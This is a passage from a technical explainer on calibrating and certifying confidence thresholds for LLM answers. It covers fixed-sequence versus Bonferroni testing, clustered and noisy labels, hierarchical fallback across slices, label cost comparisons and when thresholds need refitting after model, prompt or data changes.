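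Fixed-sequence testing usually requires fewer labels. The operator orders the thresholds before seeing the labels, normally from highest to lowest, and tests each in turn at the full δ. The operator stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. This can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ.

The table shows a hypothetical slice with a 5% limit. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction for five thresholds.

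| Threshold | Answered | Errors | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Upper bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 80 | 0 | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.95 | 140 | 1 | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 4 | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| 0.85 | 250 | 8 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.80 | 320 | 9 | 4.9% | 5.8% |

Fixed-sequence testing stops at 0.85 and keeps 0.90. With the Bonferroni correction, only 0.95 passes. An operator who tested each of the five thresholds at 95% confidence and took the lowest that passed would choose 0.80, but without a valid guarantee.

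Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm works in this last way. They call it fixed-sequence testing, but it tests every observed score at the full δ and doesn't stop after a failure. Their proof instead divides δ among the thresholds. They report average error rates, which are mostly below the limits, but not how often a threshold exceeded its limit, so their results don't show whether the guarantee holds.

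The result also depends on where the sequence starts. If the model answers only 40 requests at the highest threshold, the upper bound on its error rate is 7.2% even when all 40 answers are right. The threshold therefore fails, and testing stops. The operator should start at a threshold where the model answers enough requests, and can find one from the scores without looking at the labels. Yao and colleagues certified fewer languages when they started at 1.00 instead of 0.99. Even so, with 500 labels per language, fixed-sequence testing certified Microsoft-Decision-1 in 87% of cases in their study, compared with 23% for Bonferroni.

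In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (November 2026) try to recover some of the lost coverage. They show by counterexample that the most permissive threshold that appears to meet the target can miss it on average. Their method certifies a strict "anchor" threshold on one sample, then uses another sample to lower it by a limited amount. The limit depends on the anchor's margin, which is its coverage multiplied by the gap between its error rate and the target.

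Suppose the target is 10% and the anchor answers half of all requests with a 4% error rate. Its margin is 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 0.03. If the operator knew that margin exactly, 999 further examples would let the threshold drop past at most 33 of them, adding about 3 percentage points of coverage. The guarantee is also weaker than Clopper-Pearson's, because it covers the error rate averaged over possible calibration samples, not the error rate of the threshold the operator deploys.

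### Labels that count for less

The sample sizes above assume independent errors. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested this assumption on 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Errors on the same receipt tended to occur together, which roughly halved the effective sample size. With that much clustering, 59 answers provide about as much evidence as 30 independent ones. The same could happen with several questions about one document or from one conversation.

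Correcting for this reduced certified coverage from 17.1% to 14.0% at a 10% limit. When Gurram treated each receipt as a single example, which is the safest assumption, average coverage fell to 6.0%, and nearly half the splits had no certified threshold.

Using the same labels to train a confidence score and set its threshold does more damage. When Gurram did this with a flexible score, selective error averaged 12.7%, and 95% of splits exceeded the 10% limit. Setting the threshold on separate examples lowered the average error to 9.2%, but coverage fell from 41.6% to 26.6%.

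Tied scores can also prevent certification, because a threshold must accept or reject all answers with the same score together. Gurram set one of the signals behind the score to zero for every value. This created many ties, and certified coverage dropped from 3.0% to 0.1%. Decision models that round their probabilities to two decimal places may have a milder version of this problem.

Random labelling mistakes mainly reduce coverage. When Salem and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels used to set a threshold for Qwen3-4B, coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and reversing 10% lowered it to 8.5%. Most answers were right, so most reversals marked right answers as wrong, and the system exceeded its error limit less often. A judge that accepts wrong answers has the opposite effect and can certify a threshold that is too low.

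### Falling back from narrow groups to broad ones

Some slices never collect enough labels to certify their own threshold. Salem and colleagues arrange groups in a hierarchy so that a small group can use the threshold of a larger one. All traffic is at the top, with subject domains below it and easy, medium and hard questions within each domain. The system first tries the threshold for a question's narrowest group. If that group has no certified threshold, or the question's score falls short, the system tries the next broader group. It abstains only if the score also falls short of the global threshold.

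The broad threshold needs its own calibration because it applies only to answers that the narrow groups' thresholds have not accepted. Suppose a global threshold accepts 1,000 answers, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. The narrow groups' thresholds accept 800 of these answers, of which 16 are wrong. If the system then applies the global threshold to the remaining 200, it accepts them all, and 34 (17%) are wrong.

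Salem and colleagues therefore set each broad threshold using only the examples that the narrower groups had left unanswered. A strict guarantee requires separate labelled examples for each level of the hierarchy, and using separate examples lowered coverage by 0.6 to 5.5 points on school science questions. The version they deployed reuses the same examples at every level, so its guarantee is only approximate.

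Setting a separate threshold for each slice kept Qwen3-4B's overall error within 10% in all 500 trials but cut coverage from 84.9% to 47.8%. The Bonferroni correction for five groups accounts for about 11 of the 37 percentage points lost. For Gemma-3-4B, coverage fell from 29.4% to 8.4%.

The study's best evidence for separate thresholds is the 47% failure rate of Qwen's global threshold after the mix of questions changed. But Qwen also answered far more questions with that threshold than with the hierarchy. When Salem and colleagues made a global threshold strict enough to match the hierarchy's coverage, it protected the worst-off difficulty group about equally well. For Qwen, that group exceeded the limit in 1.0% of trials under either method, whether or not the mix changed. The hierarchy was clearly better in only one of six comparisons, for Gemma under the changed mix.

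This tie doesn't show that a stricter global threshold would work as well as separate thresholds for languages or types of task. The difficulty groups were bands of the confidence score, so a single cut-off and three separate cut-offs accept many of the same questions. Across languages or tasks, answers with the same score can differ in how likely they are to be wrong. The earlier check, which defined difficulty by another model's score, is better evidence for separate thresholds, although it did not compare the methods at equal coverage.

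### Why the global threshold failed in 11% of trials

Even when the mix of questions stayed the same, Qwen's global threshold exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, more than twice the 5% the guarantee was meant to allow. Salem and colleagues attribute this to having only about 586 calibration questions. Sample size alone can't explain it, because the Clopper-Pearson bound for a fixed threshold is valid at any sample size and becomes more cautious with fewer examples.

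The threshold search is a more likely cause. The researchers tested 100 thresholds at the full δ of 0.05 and took the most permissive one that passed, without a correction or a stopping rule. When they halved δ, the failure rate fell to 5.4%, which fits this explanation, but a stricter test would reduce failures whatever their cause.

The way they counted failures may also have contributed. They set the threshold on half of 1,172 questions and measured error on the other half, so when the calibration half had unusually few errors, the test half had more. Suppose that at a single fixed threshold the model answers 996 of the questions and gets 88 wrong, an error rate of 8.8%. In about 11% of random splits, 38 or fewer of those errors would fall in the calibration half, few enough for the threshold to pass, and at least 50 would fall in the test half, putting its error rate above 10%. A threshold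 whose true error rate was within the limit could therefore have produced the same result without any search. Repeating the experiment with fixed-sequence testing would show how much the search contributed.

### Slices that no threshold can rescue cheaply

Before labelling hundreds of answers, the operator should check whether the slice is accurate enough for any threshold to be useful. The minimum share of answers that a perfect confidence score would have to withhold, introduced earlier for retrieved documents, has a more general form in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*:

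share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

Here μ is the average error when the system answers everything, α is the target and M is the largest loss that one answer can cause. If answers are simply right or wrong, M is 1. The formula applies when μ is greater than α.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-72B extracts names from news articles with an average error of 0.24. To meet a target of 0.10, the system must withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of its outputs. The 3-billion-parameter version has an average error of 0.42 and must withhold at least 35.6%. If partial credit limited the loss from any output to 0.5, the minimum for the larger model would rise to 35%, because withholding a bad output would remove less loss.

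Real confidence scores require withholding more requests than this minimum. On gpt-6-luna, 34% of the Swahili answers in the study by Yao and colleagues were wrong, so a 5% limit would mean withholding at least 31% of requests. The threshold of 0.9 withheld 64% and still had a selective error of 5.8%.

A hundred labels are usually enough to estimate μ to within about 8 or 10 percentage points. If the minimum share of answers that must be withheld is already more than the operator can accept, labelling more answers to set a threshold won't help, and the slice needs a better model, missing documents or some other repair. If the minimum is low but the threshold withholds far more, the confidence score is the larger problem. Combining several scores may not fix it. In the same paper, combined scores raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average and never produced a certified threshold where every individual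 score had failed.

### Comparing the options by label cost

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answered examples a slice needs for a good chance of passing. The table uses the paper's example of a 10% limit, a true selective error of 5% and 95% confidence that all the certified thresholds hold. Each threshold has an 80% chance of passing.

| Approach | Answered examples per group | Total | What the guarantee covers |
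|---|---|---|---|
| One global threshold | 179 | 179 | All traffic, in the sampled mix |
| Partial pooling into 5 groups | 287 | 1,435 | Each merged group |
| 50 separate thresholds | 450 | 22,500 | Each slice |

The gap between the true error rate and the limit affects the labeling cost far more than the number of slices does. If the true error rate were 9% instead of 5%, each of the 50 slices would need 13,407 examples. Testing a stricter threshold with a lower error rate would usually be cheaper than collecting that many labels.

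Partial pooling merges similar slices so that fewer labels are needed, but a merged group can mask a slice with a high error rate. The best merge is also hard to find. In simulations by Priye and colleagues, a planner given every slice's true error rate gained 15.7 points of coverage over a simple merge into groups of similar size, but a planner using estimated rates gained only 0.5 points. Using separate data to choose among candidate merges raised the gain to 6.0 points, although random merges did almost as well.

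The merges with the best coverage may also make little sense to users. On requests to a voice assistant, allowing merges only within the same scenario lowered coverage by 17 to 25 points. If a slice matters for legal or safety reasons, the operator should keep it separate anyway.

Separate thresholds can increase coverage as long as each slice has enough labels. In a test with film recommendations and a 20% error limit, Priye and colleagues certified 65% coverage with one threshold, 79% with two or three, and 47% with 18. For an AI agent's tool calls, separate thresholds only lowered coverage, from 79% with one threshold to 41% with four. Giving more of the allowed δ to slices that are close to passing can recover a little coverage, about 1 percentage point on average when the operator has to estimate which slices those are.

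A shared recalibrator uses information about the slice to adjust the score, so one threshold can serve every slice. It needs labelled examples from many slices for training, plus a separate sample to certify the threshold. Once trained, the recalibrator built by Li and colleagues needed only 20 unlabelled questions from a new slice. But certifying one threshold on the adjusted scores gives a guarantee only for all traffic combined, not for each slice.

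Gurram's results suggest that separate thresholds help when the score is simple, but may not help when the score already uses slice information. With a simple score, dividing receipt values into three groups by how clearly each could be traced to the receipt's text, and giving each group its own threshold, raised certified coverage from about 9% to 17%. With a more flexible score that took the type of field into account, a single threshold reached 31.8% coverage with an average error of 9.6%. Adding separate thresholds to that score lowered coverage and pushed average error just above the 10% limit. The flexible score's results are averages, not certified limits, so the coverage figures for the two scores aren't directly comparable.

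The advantage of separate thresholds also depended on the data and the model. On a set of scanned forms where the model was more accurate, a single threshold certified 28.0% of values, while separate thresholds certified only 14.9%. On the same receipts with Claude Haiku 4.5 or Qwen2.5-14B, no method certified more than 0.5%.

A global fallback applies the shared threshold to small slices. It needs the fewest labels but provides no guarantee for any of those slices, so it suits ones where a wrong answer does little harm. In a small slice where errors are dangerous, the system should send requests to a person until there are enough labels to set a separate threshold.

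### When a slice earns its own threshold

The operator can start by checking the slice's errors at the shared threshold. If the error limit is 5% and a sample of 59 answers has no errors, the slice can stay at that threshold. Seven or more errors in the sample are good evidence that the slice needs a stricter threshold or a repair, because that many would occur only about 3% of the time if the true error rate were 5%. With one to six errors, the operator needs to label more answers before deciding.

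A slice may also benefit from a lower threshold if the shared one withholds many right answers. The operator should estimate the extra coverage before paying for the labels. A gain of 2 percentage points on 1,000 requests a month is only 20 more answers, which may not justify the cost of several hundred labels. If wrong answers do much more harm in one slice than in the others, that slice needs its own threshold even when its scores are accurate.

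The separate thresholds should then outperform a stricter global threshold on new data. To test this, the operator can tighten the global threshold until its total coverage matches that of the separate thresholds, then compare the error rates in each slice. If the error rates are about the same, as in the experiment by Salem and colleagues, the stricter global threshold is easier to maintain.

### When to fit the thresholds again

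A new model version requires new thresholds, and so does a compressed copy of the same model. When Salem and colleagues reduced the precision of Gemma-3-4B's weights from 16 bits to 4, coverage fell from 29.4% to 5.8%. Average error stayed within the limit, but they had set a new threshold for each version, so the result doesn't show that the old threshold would have been safe.

A new prompt can make the old threshold too lax or too strict. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the old threshold gave Qwen twice the allowed error rate but gave Llama-3.1-8B an error rate of only 4.3%. A new threshold raised Llama's coverage from 52.5% to 64.0%.

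A rise in the share of code requests can push the error rate under a global threshold over its limit, but a separate code threshold remains valid. If the requests within the code slice change, for example because users start asking about a new programming language, the code threshold needs refitting too.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* reports that thresholds moved to a new dataset failed to keep errors within a 10% limit in 14 of 16 tests. But the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new data, so even a threshold set on that data would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers to meet the limit.

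Salem and colleagues found zero coverage on TriviaQA both when they reused thresholds from Natural Questions and when they set the threshold on up to 500 labelled TriviaQA examples. They conclude that the two datasets are incompatible, but the failure is better explained by the models' accuracy or confidence scores on TriviaQA than by the reuse of a threshold.

A threshold fitted for Llama on a set of hard exam questions gave 28.8% coverage when reused on the school science questions. A new threshold fitted on 50 labels gave about the same coverage, 27.7%, and one fitted on 100 gave 55.9%. Fitting on 25 labels gave no coverage, because even if all 25 answers are right, the upper bound on the error rate is 11.3%, above the 10% limit.

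Monitoring can miss a change until many users have received wrong answers. Priye and colleagues simulated a decline in which 2.5% of a model's confident, correct answers became wrong. Their monitor detected the decline within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. Operators should therefore refit the thresholds after every known change to the model, prompt, tools or document index, without waiting for an alarm.

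Repeated refitting also adds risk. If an operator runs twelve independent monthly certifications, each with a 5% chance of accepting a bad threshold, the chance of accepting at least one bad threshold during the year is up to 46%. To have 95% confidence for the whole year, the operator has to divide δ by 12, which raises the minimum sample for a 5% limit from 59 error-free answers to 107.
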